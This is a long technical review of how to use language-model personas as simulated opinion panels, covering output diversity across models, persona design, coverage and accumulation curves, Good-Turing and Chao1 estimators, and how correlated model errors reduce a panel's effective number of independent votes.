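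Models from different developers also gave similar answers. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from a Chinese and an American company, had a similarity score of 0.81 and used several of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the 25 models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues could not determine whether shared training text, training on other models' output or something else caused the similarity.

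The similarity scores are weaker evidence of shared ideas than they seem, because two models' answers can score 0.71 without expressing the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 because they shared a topic, a format and a style.

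This would not explain all of the repetition. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, whereas Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for answers to the same request, even with a sampling method designed to increase variety.

Counting ideas directly shows the overlap between models more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 81% of the answers mentioned a river, compared with 90% of answers from the earlier 43 models. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example overstates the general problem. Still, on this topic, adding all 15 models would mostly have produced more river metaphors.

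The rarer metaphors came mostly from five models that often answered with a list of alternatives. Of the 37 metaphors in the collection, 26 appeared only in answers that offered more than one. It may therefore help to ask each panel member for several answers instead of one, though Schaeffer and colleagues did not test that instruction.

Neither study shows how varied people's answers would be. The river is an old and common metaphor, and a human panel might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that a language model had written most of them, so they excluded the answers. Anyone collecting a human reference set from paid online workers faces the same risk.

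The evidence is also indirect for values, since most of the requests in the larger collection behind Jiang and colleagues' test involved creative writing. OvertonBench is closer to the purpose of a panel, and its eight models together covered far more viewpoints than any one of them. This result is the best reason to add models, but it compares eight answers with one. Eight answers from the same model would probably also have covered more viewpoints than a single answer. A fair test would take the same number of answers from each panel and change only the mix of models. It would not show whether mixed models also work better when they exchange answers.

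### Designing personas as a set

Early large collections relied on quantity. Persona Hub, from 2024, contains one billion short personas that a model derived from a broad range of text. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a model to count the attributes in such personas and found about four in each. Nothing ensures that a sample from a collection of that size will be spread across the attitudes that matter for a particular question, and the personas can carry the biases of the model that wrote them.

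In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) designed the members of a panel as a group. Their program takes a short description of the situation and two or three dimensions on which people might differ. It first assigns each persona a position on every dimension, then has a language model write a full description of each persona to fit those positions.

To improve the program, they used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model propose changes to code and keeps the versions that score best. In each round, a candidate program created 25 personas for every questionnaire in a training set. The personas answered the questions on a five-point scale, and six metrics measured how widely their answers were spread. The search ran for 500 rounds.

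On ten new questionnaires, the 25 personas from the best program covered 82% of the possible range of scores, compared with 73% for the best of four alternatives. That range includes every combination of scores the questionnaire allows, even those that real people may never have.

Paglieri and colleagues therefore also compared 100 personas from each method with 1,000 real people's answers to a personality test:

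| Source of personas | Share of the human range covered |
|---|---|
| Evolved generator | 63% |
| Generator rewritten once by Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% |
| Sample based on US demographic statistics | 52% |
| Generator that invents formative memories | 44% |
| Names only | 28% |

A separate group of real people, scored in the same way, covered 91%. The evolved personas fell well short of that, but 98% of them were within the range of real answers, so the extra variety did not come mainly from unrealistic personas. The sample based on demographic statistics did worse, even though its demographics matched the population's. Representative ages and occupations do not guarantee a representative range of personalities, and the same may be true of opinions.

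The advantage was smaller in a practical test. Panels of 25 personas, this time using Gemini 3.5 Flash, reacted to the default plans of two imaginary services. For a food-delivery service, the evolved personas found 77% of the problems on a combined list and the version rewritten by Claude found 74%, a difference within the margin of error. For a service that helps people move to London, the figures were 79% and 74%. The American demographic sample found 54%. The combined list came from the simulated panels, so these percentages don't account for problems that every panel missed.

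The search took about 25 million model calls, but a builder does not need to repeat it because Paglieri and colleagues published their best programs, which also worked with two other models. Their main technique can also be used by hand. Most of the best programs chose evenly spaced positions on each dimension before writing any personas, then described beliefs and everyday decisions instead of childhood memories. A panel built this way overrepresents extreme positions. A builder who wants realistic proportions needs to weight the answers afterwards, which requires knowing how common each position is among real people.

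### What to change first

For a panel meant to find as many positions as possible, the evidence supports changes in this order:

1. Choose the dimensions that matter for the question, spread the personas over them, and give each a one-sentence role. Roles increased spread on all seven of Yao's models. The case for planned positions rests on Paglieri and colleagues' comparison with real people, which concerned personality and not opinions.
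2. Ask each persona one neutral follow-up question. It added variety on every model for which Yao reported separate rounds, and a second follow-up added much less.
3. Add personas before writing longer biographies. The gain from more people is uncertain, but full biographies gave little extra spread on most models. Detail deserves a separate test if the panel has to match the proportions of opinion.
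4. Try a model from another developer, with the total number of answers held constant. Keep it if it produces positions in the human reference set that the first model missed.
5. Use other languages when the panel represents people who speak them. Combine each language with a cultural cue, and have speakers check the answers.

Temperature can stay at its default. Asking generally for diverse perspectives takes almost no effort, but it doesn't replace any of these steps.

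## Measuring how coverage grows with panel size

Whether another ten personas are worth adding depends on how fast coverage is still rising, which a coverage curve shows. The curve plots the share of the human reference set that the panel covers against the number of panel members. It usually climbs steeply and then flattens. The height at which it flattens matters as much as the panel size at which it does, because one panel may level off at 95% coverage and another at 40%.

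A builder with no human reference set can only plot how many different positions the panel contains as it grows. Ecologists have long used a similar graph, called an accumulation curve, to plot the number of species found against the number of specimens collected. They have also developed ways to estimate how many species they have missed. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) traces this estimation problem from Jaccard's counts of Alpine plants, through Good and Turing's code breaking in the Second World War, to an estimate of how many words Shakespeare knew.

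### Drawing the curve

A builder who has human answers can draw a coverage curve in four steps:

1. Split the human answers at random into two equal groups. One is the reference set, and the other serves as a comparison panel made up of people.
2. Take a random subset of five simulated panel members and record the share of the reference set that they cover. Repeat this about 100 times and average the results.
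3. Do the same for subsets of 10, 20, 40 and so on, up to the whole panel.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the comparison panel, and plot both lines on the same graph.

The second line shows how much coverage the same number of real people would give.

Ecologists call this averaging over random subsets rarefaction. It removes the effect of the order in which members are added. Without it, coverage would seem to level off early in a panel that happened to start with its most unusual members. Rarefaction also lets the builder compare panels of different sizes by cutting the larger one down to the size of the smaller. Yao did this, averaging over 30 random subsets for each comparison.

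Suppose a panel produces 200 statements that express 30 types of opinion. Twelve types appear once, six appear twice, and the other 12 appear about 15 times each. A type that appears once has a 50% chance of being in a random half of the statements. One that appears twice has about a 75% chance, and the common types are almost certain to be there. A panel of half the size would therefore contain about 6 + 4.5 + 12 = 22.5 types. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

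| Statements | Different types, on average | New types per 100 extra statements |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13.4 | – |
| 50 | 17.5 | 16 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 30.0 | 7.5 |

With each doubling, it takes more statements to find a new type (about 6, then 10, then 13). Growth can still look healthy because each doubling also brings more new types than the one before (about 4, then 5, then 7.5).

Some coverage curves barely flatten as the sample grows. *Knowing when to stop* (2025) applies these methods to a catalogue of Latin chants that has grown since 1993. The number of different chants has risen almost linearly with the number of entries, so adding entries has not yet brought diminishing returns.

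### Estimating what has not appeared yet

The chance that the next statement expresses a new type is roughly the number of types seen once, divided by the number of statements. In the example, this is 12/200, or 6%. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, so it is called the Good-Turing estimate. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Turing had a simple justification for it, but Good later forgot the details.

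We can see why the Good–Turing estimate works by removing each statement in turn and checking whether its type still appears among the other 199. Only 12 statements have a type that appears nowhere else, so 6% of the statements would have been new to a panel that contained all the others.

Statisticians call the remaining 94% the "sample coverage", a term that *Estimating the Shannon Entropy Using the Pitman–Yor Process* (2026) also uses. It means that about 94% of the model's further statements will belong to types the panel already contains. It is easy to confuse with value coverage, but it doesn't measure what share of people's views the panel includes.

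A second formula, Chao1, estimates how many types are still missing. It squares the number of types seen once and divides by double the number seen twice. Here, that gives 12² / (2 × 6) = 12 missing types, for a total of about 42.

The formula follows from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. If each rare type appears λ times on average in a panel of this size, the shares of these types that appear zero times, once and twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the share that appears once and dividing by double the share that appears twice gives the share that appears zero times. In the example, λ is 1, so a rare type is as likely to be missing as to appear once.

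Chao1 is a lower bound because it underestimates the number of missing types when some rare types are much rarer than others. The model can probably produce at least 42 types, so the 30 seen in the panel are at most 71% of the total.

A related method, the smoothed Good–Turing estimator, can forecast how many new types a particular extension would add. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses it to estimate how much a language model knows but has not yet expressed. In the example, extending the panel by a small fraction *t* of its current size would add roughly 12*t* − 6*t*² types, so fifty more statements (*t* = 0.25) would add about 2.6. Extending the plotted curve is riskier. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* notes that such extensions appear to give good estimates but lack a theoretical justification.

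All these figures depend on how the software groups the statements. Suppose it wrongly counts six paraphrases of common opinions as six separate types. The panel then appears to have 36 types, 18 of them seen once. The chance of novelty rises from 6% to 9%, and the Chao1 estimate from 42 to 63. Because six errors in 200 statements can add 21 types to the estimate, a builder should check the types seen once by hand before using either formula.

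The formulas also assume that each statement is drawn independently. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a version of Chao1 to estimate how many useful prompt fragments their search had not yet found. They note that the fragments came in batches and were not fully independent.

A panel has the same problem when a model lists several opinions in one answer, because the model tends to avoid repeats within a list. If a single list contains 20 different opinions, each appears once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next opinion is new is 100%.

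It is safer to count how many personas express each type, so that a type one persona repeats three times counts as seen only once. *Knowing when to stop* similarly counts how many sources contain each chant.

### What the model can say and what people hold

Neither formula can detect an opinion that the model never produces. In the earlier example, the model can produce only six of the ten human positions. After 100 personas, each of the six has appeared about 17 times, and almost certainly none has appeared just once. Good–Turing then estimates a 0% chance that the next persona will express a new position, and Chao1 estimates a total of six positions. Both estimates are correct for the model but leave out the other four human positions.

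Spangher and colleagues note the same limit on their own estimates, which concern only what their sampling process has not yet drawn. For a panel, that process includes the model, the personas, the prompt wording and the temperature. Changing any of these may let the panel produce new positions, so the builder has to redo the estimate after each change.

The formulas are just as useful for the human answers. Suppose 60 people each give one position, and nine positions come from only one person each. The next person has about a 15% chance of holding a position missing from the reference set, so the builder should collect more human answers before relying on a precise coverage figure.

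### Curves from small panels

In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) drew an early curve of this kind for opinions generated by GPT-4. They gave the model a statement, such as "It's good to be a hard worker", and asked for an opinion with a stance, a reason and a few key words for the values behind it, such as "productivity". They then asked for more opinions, three at a time, until they had 20. GPT-4 also grouped key words with similar meanings, and they counted each group as one perspective.

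With 20 opinions, the median statement about social norms had eight groups of opinions that agreed and seven that disagreed. Claims from an online debate forum had a median of seven for each. For judging whether a text was hate speech, the medians were four and five. Story continuations formed 20 groups, so the number of answers worth collecting depends heavily on the question.

Hayati and colleagues describe this as saturation, though they accept that the curves may not have levelled off. If the 20 opinions split evenly between the two stances, each curve is based on only about ten opinions, too few to establish a plateau.

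They also paid people to write opinions. On average, the human opinions contained 10.0 groups to GPT-4's 7.9 for disagreeing with social norms, and 11.0 to 8.3 for disagreeing with debate claims. One person usually produced fewer groups than GPT-4, but two people together often matched or exceeded it.

The counts overstated how similar GPT-4 was to people. When Hayati and colleagues compared the most frequent key words for social norms, GPT-4's matched people's only 46% of the time for agreeing opinions and 40% for disagreeing ones. Even these figures may be too high, because GPT-4 also chose the key words for the human opinions.

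Zhong, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, measured how well answers to 1,649 health scenarios covered a benchmark's values. Their method, EthosAgents, used DeepSeek-R1 to invent personas for each scenario and Qwen2.5-7B to write a comment as each persona. A main model, also Qwen2.5-7B in this test, then merged the comments into one answer, and a separate model checked which values the answer covered.

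| Personas | Coverage | Percentage points gained per added persona |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.0% | – |
| 2 | 40.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 43.7% | 3.3 |
| 6 | 44.3% | 0.2 |

The coverage curve is nearly flat after three personas, possibly because of the merging step. The merged answer has limited room, so it can leave out a value that the fifth persona raised. Scoring the comments before merging them would show whether the later personas raised any new values.

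The content of the personas mattered at least as much as their number. Each one had a name, a core value, a right or duty, an ethical framework, an emotion and a role in the health system. When Zhong and colleagues removed the last three, coverage fell from 44.3% to 36.4%, which was lower than a single full persona achieved. This is compatible with the weak effect of biographical detail in Yao's experiment, because most of these attributes describe what a persona cares about rather than where it lives or what it earns.

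Personas also reduced coverage for some main models. ChatGPT covered 26.7% of the values when it answered directly and 21.1% with six personas, while Gemma-7B's coverage fell from 38.6% to 30.2%.

A panel's average can become stable long before rare views appear. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) report a pilot in which their simulations of survey results improved little beyond 30 personas per demographic group. Each persona gave a probability for every answer option, and the researchers compared the average probabilities with the real shares for each option. Because the pilot tested averages, 30 is not a guide to the size of a panel meant to find rare views.

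A stable average can still be inaccurate. Simulated answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, were about 16% away from the real shares even with 30 personas that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had invented. With a one-line description of the group instead, such as "You are Male", they were 15% away.

### Comparing a model with the same number of people

These experiments do not show how much an equal number of people would have covered. Yang, Wenger and So made that comparison in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, using three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten unrelated nouns, and writing a short Harry Potter story. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0.

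For each task, they randomly split the human texts into a reference set and a comparison sample of the same size, and repeated this 50 times. A human text counted as covered if the embedding of at least one text from the other sample was within a fixed distance of its own. The table shows the best combination of model and temperature for each task.

| Task | Sample sizes | People, smaller sample | People, full sample | Model, smaller sample | Model, full sample |
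|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 200 and 2,000 | 63% | 89% | 33% | 62% |
| Unrelated nouns | 50 and 500 | 70% | 89% | 53% | 67% |
| Harry Potter stories | 200 and 2,000 | 66% | 89% | 35% | 55% |

On every task, the model's full sample covered less than a human sample one tenth of its size. The model's coverage was still rising at the full sample size, so the curves do not show where it would level off. At that rate, though, collecting more answers from the model adds coverage more slowly than asking more people.

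To test a mix of models, Yang, Wenger and So divided a fixed total number of answers among all ten combinations of model and temperature. Coverage was 56% for the rope, 68% for the nouns and 54% for the stories. This was well above the average for a single combination, but it beat the best one only on the nouns, by one percentage point. Mixing models is therefore a reasonable choice for a builder who cannot tell in advance which will do best.

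They then kept every answer from all ten combinations, which gave the models ten times as many texts as the human sample. Coverage rose to 84%, 89% and 79%, with each added model contributing less than the ones before. All three figures were still below the human ones, though the figure for nouns was only slightly lower. They did not test one model alone with ten times as many answers, so some of this gain may come from the number of answers rather than the mix.

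The gaps were largest for unusual texts. Yang, Wenger and So ranked the human texts from the centre of the human range to its edge. At full sample size, the best model reached 70% as many rope uses as the human sample did overall, but only 41% as many among the 30% nearest the edge. The figures were 75% and 24% for the nouns, and 62% and 41% for the stories.

At the edge, the model fell further behind people on all three tasks as both samples grew from the smaller size to the full one. A panel would have to find rare views there, so its overall coverage can look acceptable even when it does poorly at finding the views the builder cares about.

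The size of the shortfall also depends on how close two texts must be to count as a match. Yang, Wenger and So set the matching distance from the typical distances between neighbouring human texts, then tried stricter and looser settings. The table gives the models' average coverage divided by the human sample's, so 1 would mean equal coverage.

| Matching distance | Uses for a rope | Unrelated nouns | Harry Potter stories |
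|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (25th percentile) | 0.205 | 0.273 | 0.355 |
| Main setting (50th) | 0.396 | 0.432 | 0.527 |
| Loose (75th) | 0.595 | 0.627 | 0.700 |
| Very loose (90th) | 0.758 | 0.819 | 0.822 |

The models cover less than people do at every setting, but the same rope answers can put their coverage at a fifth of the human figure at one setting and three quarters at another. A builder should therefore report coverage at several settings, with the human figure for each.

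Human and model judges rated 77% of the covered rope pairs as clearly similar, compared with 23% of the uncovered ones, which suggests that the main setting is fairly sensible for short answers. For the stories, only 32% of covered pairs had clearly similar events, so being covered is a much weaker sign of similarity for long texts.

The human stories in the comparison were excerpts from a fan fiction website, and their writers had not seen the prompt that the models received, so some of the gap may come from the difference in assignment. None of the three tasks involves giving an opinion, so the results are better evidence about the shape of the curves than about the coverage that a panel on values would reach.

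### Testing more than a thousand personas

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked personality coverage up to much larger panel sizes. They created personas by randomly combining 26 attributes, including age, country, political views, hobbies and personality traits, then removed incomplete or impossible combinations, leaving 1,144 personas. Four general-purpose models and four specialised in role-play each answered as all of them.

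The main task was a personality questionnaire with 44 statements, each rated from 1 to 5. Answers from 2,058 Americans formed the human reference set. Each set of 44 ratings is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, and Xiao and colleagues measured the cloud of simulated points in three ways:

- **Coverage.** They drew a sphere around each real person, reaching as far as one of that person's near neighbours. Coverage is the share of spheres that contain at least one simulated persona.
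- **Evenness.** The Hopkins statistic compares distances from simulated personas to their nearest neighbours with distances from random points to the nearest persona. A score of about 0.5 means a natural scatter, a score near 1 means tight clusters, and a score near 0 means an artificially regular grid.
- **Complexity.** This estimates how many independent directions the answers vary in around a typical point. It is low if, for example, every persona who is more talkative is also more organised and more anxious by a matching amount.

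They also measured two properties of the personas, fidelity and the trait gap. Each persona had an assigned level (low, neutral or high) for each of five personality traits. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the assigned level and the level shown in the persona's answers, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. The trait gap is the distance between the average "high" and "low" persona, in standard deviations within those groups.

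| Source of answers | Coverage | Evenness | Complexity | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
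| CoSER-Qwen-32B (role-play) | 0.56 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B (role-play) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Human coverage is 1.00 by definition, because every sphere extends to another person in the same set. A fresh sample of people would probably score lower, as the 91% in Paglieri and colleagues' personality test suggests. The models' shortfall is therefore somewhat smaller than it appears in the table.

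The three measures detect different failures. Qwen3-4B reached 80% of the human neighbourhoods, but its answers varied in only about half as many directions as people's. MiniMax-M2-Her reached only 6% of the human neighbourhoods, so nearly all of its variety was in places where the real people were not. It also had the most natural scatter and the highest complexity, so without human data it would look like the best model.

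To test whether a larger panel would help, Xiao and colleagues drew random subsets of 50 to 1,100 personas, in steps of 50, with five draws at each size. Human coverage rose quickly and levelled off near its maximum. The models gained little coverage or complexity as the subsets grew, and their answers became more clustered. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the model and that adding personas does not solve it.

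The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated the differences between those personas. Every model with a fidelity above 0.9 had a trait gap above 6, and Qwen3-32B tied for the highest fidelity and had the widest gap. This makes sense, since a model can rank personas perfectly by giving every "high" persona a 5 and every "low" persona a 1, which leaves none in between, where many real people are.

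Xiao and colleagues compare these gaps with typical personality differences between human groups, which are 0.1 to 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because the simulated groups differ by design in the trait the questionnaire measures. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top third of people differ from the bottom third by about 4 on the same scale. By that standard, the gaps for Qwen3-4B and CoSER-Llama-8B are ordinary, while the gap for Qwen3-32B is more than three times as wide as it should be.

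Coverage was lower in models with extra training for role-play than in the models they were based on. It fell from 0.47 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 for the CoSER model based on it, and from 0.64 for Qwen3-32B to 0.56 and 0.38 for the two models based on it. A builder who chooses a model because it stays in character may therefore get a narrower panel.

How the models compared depended on the task. On the personality questionnaire, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the middle answer 84% of the time, but on 131 moral dilemmas, also rated from 1 to 5, it used the widest range of answers of any model. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on the personality questionnaire but the narrowest range on the dilemmas. On 17 of the dilemmas, all 1,144 personas gave the same answer. The dilemmas had no human reference set, so a wide range of answers to them is not evidence of good coverage.

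Xiao and colleagues also had each persona introduce itself three times. On average, the introductions mentioned gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%. Personas that differ mainly in class may therefore add less than one would expect from their descriptions. For MiniMax-M2-Her, 83% of the variation in style came from differences between repeated answers by the same persona. This kind of randomness can cause some of the growth in an accumulation curve, and a builder can measure the randomness by running each persona more than once.

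The personas came from many countries, while the human answers came only from the United States. Xiao and colleagues argue that answers from people worldwide would be even harder to cover. They also prompted Qwen3-32B with profiles of the same 2,058 Americans, and its answers still formed separate clusters, while the people's answers were spread out. They did not test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the size of the gap for those models is unknown.

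### When new personas add opinions but not coverage

Yao's results seem to show the opposite. Panels of 20 personas produced more groups of opinions than panels of five on nearly every question and with all seven models, and most groups from one set of five personas had no match in another set. Three differences between the experiments can explain the conflicting results.

The first is panel size. Yao increased the panel from five personas to 20, while Xiao and colleagues started at 50. In the example with six available positions, the first 20 personas produce nearly all of them and the next thousand add almost nothing. The two studies' findings could therefore come from different parts of the same curve.

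The tasks also differ. Yao's personas wrote freely, so a teacher and a nurse can make much the same argument and each add an observation from work. Xiao and colleagues compared people's full sets of answers to a questionnaire with 44 statements and five possible answers to each. As with the Goodreads reviews, a panel can include nearly every individual opinion and still lack most combinations of opinions.

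The last difference is that Yao had no human reference set. Yao acknowledges that measures of variety could reward implausible or off-topic views. Xiao and colleagues' coverage measure gave credit only for answers close to a real person's. MiniMax-M2-Her did worst on that measure, though it would do well on a measure of variety.

No experiment has yet applied both measures to the same set of opinions, but a builder with human answers can do so by plotting the number of different opinions and the coverage as one panel grows. If both are still rising, more personas are worth adding as long as missing a view would be worse than paying to find it. If only the number of opinions is rising, the builder should read the newest ones and ask a few people whether they hold them. If both are flat and coverage is well below the human line, the money is better spent on a different model, new dimensions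 for the personas, or interviews with the people the panel has missed.

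## Estimating how many independent opinions a panel holds

Agreement among 20 simulated viewpoints counts as 20 separate pieces of evidence only if the viewpoints make their mistakes independently. If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, the panel is equivalent to a smaller number of independent viewpoints, and a builder can estimate that number.

Most of the measurements come from questions with a right answer, such as mathematics problems. Questions about values need a different definition of error, because nobody can mark a value as wrong.

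### Why correlation limits a panel

Each member scores 1 on a question it gets wrong and 0 on a question it gets right. The correlation *r* between two members' scores is 0 if their mistakes coincide only by chance, and 1 if they get exactly the same questions wrong. If two members each got 30 of 100 questions wrong and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about nine. If both were wrong on 17 instead, *r* would be (0.17 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.38.

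Now average the scores of *n* members. Suppose each score has variance σ² (a measure of how much it varies) and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the sum contains σ² once for each member and *r*σ² once for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent members would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

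*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For nine members with a correlation of 0.391, the effective number is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, about 2.6 here.

| Members | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.391 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
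| Ceiling | none | 10 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The formula comes from survey statistics, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble one another, such as neighbours. It also applies to human crowds and teams of AI agents. The ceiling holds only while new members are as correlated with the panel as existing ones, so adding a member that makes different mistakes can raise it.

The effective number describes how stable an average is, not how accurate it is. If every member overstates support for a policy by ten percentage points, the average is ten points too high however many members there are.

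### The Condorcet jury theorem

The idea that a large panel is likely to be right goes back to a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose independently between two options, and each voter has the same chance, above 50%, of being right. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of nine, and about 98% in a group of 25.

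Language models usually violate the assumption of independence. In the extreme case, all nine voters are right and wrong on the same questions, so the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as each voter alone.

### What disagreement adds to an average

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) show in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* that when members give numbers instead of votes, the squared error of the panel's average exactly equals the members' average squared error minus their spread. Spread is the average squared distance between each member's answer and the panel's average.

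Suppose 50% of people support a policy, and three panel members estimate the figure at 50%, 60% and 70%. Their average estimate is 60%, which has a squared error of 100. The members' squared errors are 0, 100 and 400, or about 167 on average. The squared distances of their estimates from the 60% average are 100, 0 and 100, or about 67 on average. Subtracting 67 from 167 gives 100, the squared error of the average estimate.

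Because spread cannot be negative, the squared error of the panel's average is never larger than the members' average squared error. The panel's average can still be less accurate than the best member, which in this example was exactly right.

A builder can calculate the spread without knowing the right answers, but needs them to calculate the members' errors. If all three members had answered 60%, the spread would have been zero and the average would have been just as wrong. Spread isn't valuable in itself either, because a member that differs from the others by being badly wrong increases both the spread and the members' average error.

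### Nine models worth about two votes

The panel size of nine and the value 0.391 come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel had nine models from seven developers: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In AlphaNLI, it chose the more plausible of two explanations. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. Every item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

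To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli simulated each model's votes separately, keeping its usual mistakes on easy, medium and hard items.

| Dataset | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single model | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

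The panel fell 8 to 22 percentage points short of independent voting, and the best single model matched or beat the panel every time. However, finding that model required the answer key. Without it, a builder would do no better on average than picking a model at random. On MNLI, a random pick would have been right about 67.5% of the time, and the panel's vote was 4.5 points more accurate.

Agreement among the models was weaker evidence of a correct label than it seemed. On MNLI, all nine models gave the same label for 319 items, and 9% of those labels were wrong. If the models had voted independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

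Changing the prompt wording, the order of the labels or the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

Kohli also reports effective numbers of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for people on the three datasets, about twice the models' figures. To get these numbers, Kohli drew ten labels for each item at random from the pool of 100 instead of using the records of real groups. This treats the people who gave the labels as interchangeable.

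The comparison also favours people, because the same 100 labels define the right answer. So there can be no item that nearly everyone got wrong, whereas all nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items. People's mistakes may well overlap less than models' do, but these figures don't reliably measure how much less.

### More accurate models share more mistakes

The overlap extends beyond Kohli's nine models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford benchmark. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on the first set, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% on the second, where it would give 33%.

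More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. On HELM, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts about 14 points more agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only two points more when they come from the same company. On the Hugging Face questions, accuracy added about five points and a shared company seven. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the pattern, since two accurate models that correctly answer a mislabelled question are counted as making the same mistake.

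A test with newer models supports the same conclusion. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. The table shows results for the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of such comparisons.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
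| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The mixed panel had the most effective votes, but the three leading models had the most accurate majority. Weak members can add independence and still lower a panel's accuracy overall. On a second collection of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% versus 68.0% for the leading three.

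The effective number can rise as decisions get worse. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on items where judges with a known bias agreed, which made the majority wrong on nearly all of those items. With 20% of the labels reversed, only 79% of the decisions with the strongest majorities were right, but the calculated effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. This happened because the average correlation does not reveal when a group of judges fails together on particular items.

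Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of accuracy from that of correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and *r* is 0.36, the two models accept the same 9.8% of them. Lowering *r* to 0.26 reduces this overlap to 8.2%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

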